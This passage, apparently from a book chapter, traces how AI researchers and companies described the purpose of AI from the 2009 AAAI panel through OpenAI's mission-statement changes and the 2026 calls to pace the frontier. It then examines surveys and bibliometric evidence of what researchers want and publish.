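AI researchers disagree about which goal to pursue and whether the field needs one, but many now describe the purpose of their work in similar words. Since 2009, they have increasingly emphasised public benefit in documents about what AI is for. By the end of 2026, the heads of two leading companies were also asking for limits on how fast AI advances or how intelligent it becomes.

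### A reassuring panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel of 25 leading researchers, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University, to study AI's long-term effects on society. AAAI asked the panel to consider whether machines might match or surpass people, and to respond to fears of losing control, including I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

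*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable about these risks, and concentrating on nearer problems. These included protecting privacy, making machines explain their reasoning, and deciding who is liable when an autonomous system makes a harmful mistake. The panel also worried that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to study their victims at length before attacking them, though the chairs knew of no such case.

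The panellists agreed that researchers should do more work on verifying how complex systems will behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that they could study how likely one was. But they treated public benefit as the natural result of AI research, as long as someone dealt with the "rough edges", and Horvitz and Selman did not suggest that the field had been pursuing the wrong goal.

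The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering DNA, and Horvitz and Selman wanted to recall their example of social responsibility. They admitted that the comparison went no further, because the biologists had recently suspended some of their research over how fast it was moving, whereas AI scientists called their progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Some panellists thought the urgency came from people outside the field, at a time when Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* was about to become a film.

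### From an open letter to a single goal

Six years later, many of the same people were more willing to say that the field needed to change. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories called for research "not only on making AI more capable, but also on maximizing the societal benefit". They described this as a significant expansion of a field that had so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose".

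That phrase fairly describes what Russell calls the standard model, in which the same algorithm can serve any objective. "Expansion" was a careful word, because it didn't imply that anyone should stop making machines more capable. People who thought intelligence was the proper goal of AI could sign the letter without giving anything up, and many did.

More than 70 people had signed the open letter by 11 January, according to a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). More than 11,000 eventually signed. They included the three founders of DeepMind; Ben Goertzel, who had popularised the term AGI; Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI runs on; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that AI would kill everyone. At least eight members of the AAAI panel signed, including both chairs, and the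 letter credits the panel as one of the projects behind it.

The signatories did not define "beneficial". They came closest when they wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but a system that did what a fraudster wanted would also meet that standard. They left the question of whose wishes should count to future research in subjects from economics to computer security.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes the 2015 letter as "just one step". The next step was a second conference, at Asilomar, where participants drew up 23 principles. The first, as reproduced in a California resolution available from LegiScan, is that AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". This principle includes benefit in the definition of the goal, whereas the letter's signatories had asked for benefit as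 well as capability.

"Undirected intelligence" is not quite fair to the older view, since even a chess program or a spam filter has an objective that somebody gave it. The complaint was that researchers as a profession took no view on which objectives were worth having. The last principle sets out such objectives, at least for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Its developers should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefit all humanity, not a single state or organisation.

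The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* page lists about 3,500 signatories, including 1,200 researchers in AI or robotics. The total is less than a third of the number who signed the 2015 letter. People may have been warier of a stronger statement, or the principles may have received less publicity.

### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's appeal about the company's later restructuring, quotes a message that co-founder Sam Altman wrote earlier in 2015. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that the technology should belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, while the people who built it could earn what they would at a successful start-up.

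OpenAI stated in its 2018 Charter that its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It promised to put its duty to humanity first and to avoid uses of AGI that harm people or "unduly concentrate power". Unusually, it also promised that if another careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

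In the Charter, OpenAI also argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. This is plausible, since a laboratory that has fallen behind can't decide how anyone uses the best models. But by this reasoning, a company aiming at benefit and one aiming only at intelligence would both try to build the most capable model, and an outsider would have trouble telling them apart.

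### OpenAI's tax returns

American charities have to describe their mission every year on Form 990, a public tax form. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions for the tax years 2016 to 2024. He explains that the text has legal weight because the tax authority can use it to check whether a charity is keeping to its purpose.

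| Tax years | Stated aim | Safety | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2016–17** | To advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, as part of a larger community and openly | To help the world build "safe AI technology" | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| **2018–19** | The same, without the passage on community and openness | The same | The same |
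| **2020** | The same, without "as a whole" | The same | The same |
| **2021** | To build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | To develop and "responsibly deploy" safe AI itself | The same |
| **2022–23** | To build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same, with "safely" now in the aim as well | The same |
| **2024** | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | No mention | No mention |

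Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI included public benefit every year, but changed how it described its own role much more. At first it said it wanted to advance AI and help others make it safe. From 2021 it said it would build the technology itself.

After OpenAI's return for 2024 became public in November 2025, Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of non-profits at Tufts University, drew attention to the loss of "safely" from the mission statement. The word had appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, though every return before the one for 2024 mentioned safety in some form. OpenAI's *Form 990 (2020)*, for example, mentions "safe AI technology". Some of the coverage exaggerated the change. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that the word "was found in every IRS filing previously" (*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*), but the list of texts in her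 own article contradicts this. Her list also has six different wordings, which makes five changes, not six.

The new mission statement in OpenAI's tax return matches the one in the Charter it had published seven years earlier, except that it omits the Charter's definition of AGI. The return also leaves out the promise that follows in the Charter, to try to "build safe and beneficial AGI". When OpenAI announced its restructuring, it said that its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity".

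Ebrahim, in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, thinks the change means that OpenAI is putting profits ahead of safety. He links it to the restructuring of October 2025, which turned OpenAI's business into a more conventional for-profit company. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 had made this a condition, and without it their money would have become debt. The dates are consistent with his account. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Altman signed in November 2024, still has both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, but the next filing, a year later, has neither.

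The phrase about financial return had been hard to defend since 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and offered Microsoft up to 100 times its initial investment. Removing it arguably made the tax filing more accurate. That reasoning doesn't apply to removing "safely", since a company can promise both safety and profit.

The restructuring added some protections. The non-profit foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a product, and the company's board must consider only the mission, not the company's finances, when deciding safety questions. Ebrahim argues that the foundation has given up nearly three quarters of its control because it kept only 26 per cent of the shares. But the foundation also appoints the company's entire board, which may matter more than its shares. His stronger objection is that all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they would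 be supervising themselves, and that the mission no longer mentions safety.

In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeated the mission and added five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It uses the term AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter, and omits the promise to stop competing. Altman expects instead that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious safety problems before it continues.

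Altman also used the goal of benefit to explain his company's spending. He wrote that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power, despite its relatively small revenue, because it believes in "a future of universal prosperity". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* describes this as a defence of decisions that OpenAI had already made. Altman could be defending those decisions and still sincerely believe that cheap AI will make everyone richer. But the goal does little to constrain the company, because it could have justified buying fewer computers just as well as buying more.

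### The other large companies

DeepMind's founders used to summarise their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Later the company described itself as solving intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity. Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with another laboratory, says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The second half of the original plan already implied benefit, but the current mission no longer mentions solving intelligence, which was the plan's first step.

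Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. From the start, its stated purpose has been to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the interests of society as well as those of shareholders. Ebrahim points out that the board decides how to weigh those interests and which harms to report. OpenAI's business now has the same legal form.

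Mark Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He said people should direct it towards their own aims, and contrasted this with using it centrally to automate all valuable work. That sounds like Engelbart's hope of extending human abilities. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Microsoft, set out a plan for "humanist superintelligence". He wanted very capable systems that would always serve people and work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, within limits.

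Meta and Microsoft both still aim to exceed human intelligence, but Meta calls its goal "personal superintelligence" and Microsoft calls its goal "humanist superintelligence". The two terms reflect different ideas of benefit. Meta's plan would succeed if individuals got more of what they wanted, while Microsoft's also requires that the machines stay under control. Each plan suits the company's business, since Meta makes products for individuals and Microsoft sells mainly to organisations that want to keep control of their software.

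### Calls to slow down

Others meanwhile concluded that AI could be beneficial only if its developers held back. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute asked for research on how to gain the benefits of AI. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed that statement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

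Within the industry, the slogan was "pacing the frontier", where the frontier means the most capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, links the phrase to an open letter by employees of the leading laboratories. The phrase was already in use on 19 August, when Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the state of the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do anything similar.

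In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI might advance faster than researchers could understand and control it. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Zuckerberg disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security concerns. So he accepted that a company should sometimes wait, but thought each company could judge this for itself.

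Later that month Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

Amodei and Altman both went further on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei wanted to improve the model's security and "the quality of its alignment". Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which models build more powerful models without people.

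UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from increasing its models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments have continued, so the pause is partial. Amodei argued that voluntary measures were not enough and asked for a law requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement.

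A few hours later OpenAI published a post in which Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also wanted developers to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

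Limiting a model's intelligence requires a way to measure it. OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model predicts three words in turn and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives an average of 1/4. The perplexity is one divided by this average, or 4, as if the model had chosen each time among four equally likely words.

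Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is nearly the same as the compression test that some researchers once proposed as a replacement for Turing's game. It is convenient because developers calculate something like it throughout pretraining. But further training can make a model much better at a task such as breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Language models also became better than most people at guessing the next word well before they matched people at most kinds of work, so perplexity is a poor guide to how far ahead of people a model is.

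The post treats keeping people in control of AI as a separate aim from aligning it, one that might justify giving up some of the benefits. This idea is more radical than the post's choice of measure. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman and Brockman's statement that even if developers built "perfectly aligned AI", something vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. On Russell's proposal, by contrast, a machine that reliably served people's preferences could be as intelligent as its designers could make it.

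They wanted development to continue under common standards, so that a cautious company would not fall behind a careless one. The same post calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore remarked sarcastically that the head of one of the world's biggest AI laboratories was himself in a position to act on his worries. Mowshowitz, who supports slowing down, complained that Amodei opens his essays by asserting, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

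### Why the statements changed

People who think AI is dangerous often say the goal changed because Wiener and Russell gave good reasons to worry about machines that pursue the wrong objective, and researchers eventually listened. Some individual cases fit this explanation. Altman's 2015 message shows that, before he helped to found a company, he had thought about whether humanity could stop developing AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, became much more worried in 2023 and said so publicly.

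Most of the argument was very old, which counts against this explanation. Wiener and Good had both made their cases by 1965, and the field's stated goal hardly changed for the next forty years. The members of the AAAI panel reviewed Good's idea and were not persuaded. Eight of them signed the 2015 letter, but they could have done so without changing their minds, since the panel had already recommended more research on verifying how systems behave, and the letter doesn't mention an intelligence explosion.

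Technical success, which makes a machine's purpose harder to ignore, fits the dates better. In 2009, AI scientists were disappointed with their progress. In 2012, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies began to hire deep-learning researchers in large numbers. The 2015 letter cited "remarkable successes" in recognising speech and images, and a cycle in which small improvements were worth large sums and so attracted more investment. Its signatories gave this progress as their reason for writing.

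The calls to slow down also followed a period of rapid progress. Landymore mentions a series of hacks in which people used AI, or were suspected of using it, and a claimed AI solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But growing capability alone can't explain why people talked about safety. The AAAI panel met before the breakthroughs, and OpenAI dropped "safely" from its tax return when its models were far more capable than when it added the word.

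Success also doesn't explain who organised the statements. In a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that communities interested in effective altruism and existential risk had built AI safety into a field through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, supported by large donations. The people behind the early statements were well connected. Jaan Tallinn, who made his money from Skype, co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and CSER. Elon Musk signed the 2015 letter and was a director of OpenAI until February 2018.

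Donors also paid for OpenAI's early work. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database of OpenAI's tax returns, shows contributions of about $130 million from 2016 to 2019. The returns for 2017 to 2021 list Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as a director. Without this money, OpenAI and its Charter might not have existed, and OpenAI's researchers would perhaps have stayed at companies with more conventional aims.

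The same returns suggest that philanthropy can't account for what happened later. Contributions to the non-profit fell to $2.7 million in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021, by which time Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI kept promising to benefit humanity, and it added "safely" in its return for 2022, when it received $1,611 in contributions. Donors might have influenced the company through the directors and staff they had helped bring in, but it no longer depended on their money. Philanthropists didn't set up the AAAI panel either, which was the idea of the field's own society.

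The remaining explanation is that companies needed the public, governments and employees to trust them. A firm that says its product may transform the world will be asked why it should be allowed to build it, and "to benefit humanity" is a better answer than "to make money". Reed Albergotti made a commercial version of this argument about the September statements in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026), suggesting that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. UA.News noted that Amodei's second essay was his first major one since Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, when it reportedly raised $81.3 billion.

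The need for trust explains why the missions are so general. A company can announce that it will benefit all of humanity without naming anything it will refuse to do. The need for trust may also explain why the 2026 principles omit the Charter's most specific promise, to stop competing. But it explains less well how the change began. Most of the prominent people who signed the 2015 letter were academics with nothing to sell, and few members of the public were then asking AI companies to justify themselves.

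Companies have also recently risked some business to earn trust. Anthropic could lose customers through a six-week delay if a competitor releases a better model first, and investors who have just bought shares may not welcome the delay. A cynic can reply that a short delay is an easy way to advertise, or that the companies want rules that would burden smaller rivals. The public has only the companies' word for how much the pauses hurt them.

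The most plausible account combines these explanations, with each accounting for a different part of the change. Technical success best explains why so many researchers were ready to sign a statement in 2015 when they had felt no urgency in 2009. The statement's content came from older arguments, and a small group of organisers and donors arranged for researchers to endorse it together. Once the companies were large, they had commercial reasons to keep talking about public benefit, whether or not anyone still believed in it.

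Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January 2027. A company that mainly wanted to look responsible would be reluctant to do that after a competitor had overtaken it, so Anthropic's decision will provide some evidence of its motives.

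## What researchers say they want and what they publish

Most AI researchers have no say in their employer's mission statement, and very few could delay a model's release. They may share the aims their institutions announce, or they may just be doing their jobs. Two ways to find out are to ask them and to read the papers they write for each other.

### A choice between AGI and acceptable risk

AAAI, the society whose 2009 panel saw little cause for alarm, set up a new presidential panel in 2024. Its members included Stuart Russell and both chairs of the earlier panel, Horvitz and Selman. The society's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, also wanted to hear from the wider membership, so AAAI ran a survey. According to its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025), 475 people answered. Of these, 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent worked in corporate research.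 About a fifth of all respondents were students.

The result closest to a statement of aims is that 77 per cent of respondents gave priority to "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23 per cent to "the direct pursuit of AGI". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes these figures from AAAI's summary.

These figures add up to 100 per cent, so respondents apparently had to choose one option. This makes the majority look more united than it probably was. Researchers who think AGI would be a disaster would choose the first option, as would those who think AGI is impossible and those who write software for reading X-rays and have no opinion about AGI. Even someone who wants AGI as soon as possible might choose the first option, if they want it to be reasonably safe. The second option appeals only to people who would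 put AGI ahead of an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and even the companies trying to build AGI don't describe their aim that way.

Other answers in the survey support this reading. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that most respondents either opposed halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems, or thought nobody could enforce a halt. It also reports that 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them may have put AGI second because they didn't expect to achieve it, whatever they thought of the goal.

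The respondents also selected themselves, first by taking part and then by choosing which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied systems. Most of AAAI's percentages for the section on ethics and safety are exact multiples of 1/160 (58.75 per cent, for example, is 94 out of 160), which suggests that about 160 people answered that section. If a similar number answered the question on AGI, the 77 per cent would be about 123 people.

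The small number of respondents matters less than how they came to answer. A random sample of 160 would usually give a figure within about 7 percentage points of the truth. But if AI researchers were evenly divided, and those who preferred the cautious option were three and a third times as likely to answer, the survey would still have found 77 per cent in favour of it.

Nobody knows whether this happened, but respondents do seem to have chosen sections on subjects they already cared about. Fewer than a third chose the section on embodied AI, and 74 per cent of those who answered it said the subject was at least somewhat relevant to their own research. AAAI also found that 67.5 per cent considered ethics and safety relevant to their research, and this figure is probably too high for the same reason.

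### What researchers worry about

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 complete responses, about 4 per cent of those invited. Just over three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

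These researchers were positive about AI on the whole. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87 per cent thought the benefits outweighed the risks or balanced them, while 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57 and 28 per cent. The 87 per cent includes people who thought the benefits and risks were equal, so it isn't a measure of enthusiasm.

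The survey also included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues read 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, putting some answers in two or three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Only 4.0 per cent named alignment and control, and 3.4 per cent existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

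The percentages depend on how finely the categories are divided. Worries about advanced AI, unspecified safety problems and human disempowerment each have their own category. Adding these to alignment and existential risk gives at most 12 per cent, which would put them ahead of malicious use. But malicious use would also grow if it included fraud and manipulation.

Asking people what worries them most also doesn't show how many take a particular danger seriously. Many homeowners insure against fire, but few would name it as their biggest worry. Researchers could likewise support a lot of work on controlling AI while worrying more from day to day about fake news.

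Experts' worries remain scattered even when each expert can choose more than one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, including policy advisers as well as researchers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they picked their top three concerns from a list of 24. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8 per cent.

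Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method that groups people who give similar patterns of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary of the results, 40.9 per cent of the scientists were ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, while 20.6 per cent were positive and 9.5 per cent sceptical. Among the public, 21.2 per cent were ambivalent, 4.4 per cent positive and 25.3 per cent sceptical. Ambivalent people have good reason to care what AI is for, since they believe it could do great harm or great good.

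Researchers in the London survey clearly preferred more government funding for AI in healthcare and education, and were much less keen on military AI. A majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. One respondent complained that AI "helps me with my intellectual tasks, while I want AI to do my laundry".

Nearly a quarter of the free-text answers were about how people use AI after it leaves the laboratory. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. This resembles the older attitude that the 2015 open letter described as "neutral with respect to purpose". But two thirds of the respondents also agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects, which is hard to reconcile with strict neutrality.

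### Support for more safety research

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. It has asked researchers who published at leading AI conferences how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. The questionnaire defines safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable, with examples ranging from preventing bias to studying long-term threats to humanity.

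| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Want safety research to have more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2016** | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| **2022** | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| **2023** | 2,778 | 15% | about 70% |
| **2024** | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

The first two rows come from AI Impacts' own earlier reports. DailyAI gives the percentage for 2023, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results for 2024. AI Impacts collected the 2024 results in December of that year but did not publish them until September 2026.

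This is the best evidence that researchers' opinions have changed. The increase came almost entirely between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so ChatGPT and the company statements that followed cannot have caused it. The real change may be larger than the table shows. Safety research was already getting more money and attention in 2022 than in 2016, so a person who asked for "more" in both years was asking for a higher level the second time.

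Researchers can want more safety research without wanting AI development to slow down. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts also asked what pace of development would make researchers most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 9 per cent.

AI Impacts' results on extreme risks look very different from those of O'Donovan and colleagues, but the two are compatible. In 2024, 51 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A person can give a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something they think is almost certain.

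O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future, and point out that the organisation focuses on existential risk. Their criticism is a good reason to be careful with the surveys' probabilities, since nobody has a track record of predicting events of this kind. It applies less to the question about safety research, because respondents only had to say what they want, not make a forecast.

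*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the report on the 2023 survey, describes the steps taken to reduce bias and to check whether some groups were more likely to take part. The falling response rate is still a concern. In 2024, nine out of ten people who received the invitation did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because AI Impacts finds respondents through conference papers and journal articles, and these companies now publish fewer of them.

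A more recent poll suggests that support for slowing down may have grown, but it doesn't establish a trend. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026, soon after Amodei's first essay on pacing the frontier. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 15.7 per cent a temporary pause, and a quarter preferred the current pace. Even a random sample of this size could easily be wrong by 10 points, and Cybernews asked about the most powerful models, whereas AI Impacts had asked about AI in general.

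### Whether the same people have changed their minds

No survey has shown the same researchers changing their view of what AI is for. AI Impacts recruits people who have recently published papers, so largely different people answer each time, and the field has grown very quickly. If the field tripled in size between 2016 and 2022, the existing researchers kept their opinions, and 79 per cent of the newcomers wanted more safety research, overall support would have risen from 49 to 69 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

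The field would still have changed, but because AI had attracted or trained a new kind of researcher. Arguments and open letters would perhaps have persuaded few of those already in the field.

Surveying different people each time can also hide a change in opinion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included some people who had answered AI Impacts' questions in 2016. Researchers new to the survey gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to the 2058 date that the 2016 respondents had given for a similar milestone. But the people who answered both times had moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076.

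That survey tracked people's forecasts, not their aims. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also covers forecasts, and describes a panel of scientists, industry leaders and others who are asked every month how they expect AI to develop. Researchers can come to expect AGI ten years sooner without becoming more or less eager to build it.

Comparing separate surveys can't fill the gap, because small differences in wording matter. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports that 58 per cent of language-processing researchers agreed that AGI should be an important concern for their field. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 42 per cent of AI experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The remaining 58 per cent in the 2025 survey are not equivalent to the 58 per cent in the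 2022 survey, because they include people who had no opinion. In the 2022 survey, an "important concern" could also be something to build as well as something to fear, and the organisers deliberately left AGI undefined.

To find out whether researchers have changed their aims, someone would have to ask the same people several years apart what they would count as success in their own work. Without such a study, the papers are the best record of what researchers did at different times, though they contain only what authors chose to write for reviewers.

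### The values in influential papers

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, drawn from two leading conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). They looked in each paper for the reasons given for the project, the qualities presented as good, and any harm the authors thought the work might do.

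They found that 15 per cent of the papers explained how the project was connected to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed its potential for harm. Authors appealed to technical merits far more often. Performance came up in 96 per cent of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89 per cent, efficiency in 84 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent.

The founders of AI could have claimed the same kinds of merit. Birhane and colleagues argue that even these apparently technical values reflect assumptions about whom research should serve. For example, a paper might measure efficiency by how well a method handles very large datasets, which matters more to a large company than to someone with one old computer.

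Researchers may care about society even when their papers don't mention it. Someone who proves that a training method is faster usually has no particular use in mind, and reviewers might see a paragraph about curing disease as padding. The most cited papers are also likely to present general methods, because researchers on all kinds of projects can use them. Ordinary papers from a medical AI conference would probably mention patients much more often.

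But if authors leave out social benefit because reviewers don't need to hear about it, then the field can reward a paper that doesn't mention it. By contrast, almost all the authors mentioned performance.

The most recent papers in the study date from 2019, before large language models became consumer products and before NeurIPS began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the wider effects of their work. The results therefore can't show what papers contain now, but they do show that the most influential papers rarely mentioned benefits outside the field in the years around the 2017 Asilomar principles.

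Some of the same researchers later studied how published work is used. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (2025), Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues compared computer-vision papers with the patents that cite them. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold. The papers often described people as "objects" to detect or track, so a reader could easily miss that a method was for watching people, and a count of the harms that authors discuss would not include it.

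### The share of research devoted to safety

Counting papers by subject avoids having to interpret researchers' motives. In *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety accounted for about 2 per cent of all AI research. It counted some 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and the yearly number more than quadrupled over that time. The count ends just as ChatGPT appeared, so it does not measure the field today.

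The category must be broad. Relatively few researchers were then studying how to keep control of machines more intelligent than people, and they could not have written 30,000 articles in six years. Most of the articles presumably concern the safety of ordinary systems, such as whether a self-driving car still recognises a stop sign with a sticker on it.

An even broader definition of safety research could include work on making language models more factual, since a model that invents the dose of a medicine is unsafe. In the 2025 report, AAAI describes this work as arguably the biggest area of AI research today, so safety would then be one of the field's main occupations. But a model that makes fewer mistakes is also more capable and easier to sell, so a company would want to pay for this research even if it cared nothing for public benefit.

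AI Impacts' definition deals with this difficulty by relying on the research's main aim. That makes sense in a questionnaire, but someone counting papers usually can't tell what that aim was. Two researchers might write a paper on factual accuracy together, one to protect patients and the other to raise a benchmark score.

AAAI also reports that ethics and safety, social good and sustainability have become central themes at all the major AI conferences. This is compatible with the 2 per cent, because a topic can be a central theme without making up a large share of the papers. One respondent to the society's survey was frustrated that their students graduate and "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

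The 72 per cent of researchers who want safety to have more priority may be sincere, even though only 2 per cent of articles are about it. The survey question was about what society should prioritise, and a person can want more research on a subject that somebody else is better qualified to study. The question also didn't cover how much more respondents wanted. Many of those who said "more" might be satisfied if the share rose from 2 to 4 per cent, which would leave 96 per cent of articles on other subjects.

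Both kinds of evidence are weakest for the companies that build the most capable models. Their researchers are hard to reach through lists of authors, and much of their work never becomes a paper. For example, Anthropic's transfer of engineers to safety work in November 2026 will show up in a count of articles only if the engineers publish their results.

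## Whether more capable machines are more beneficial by default

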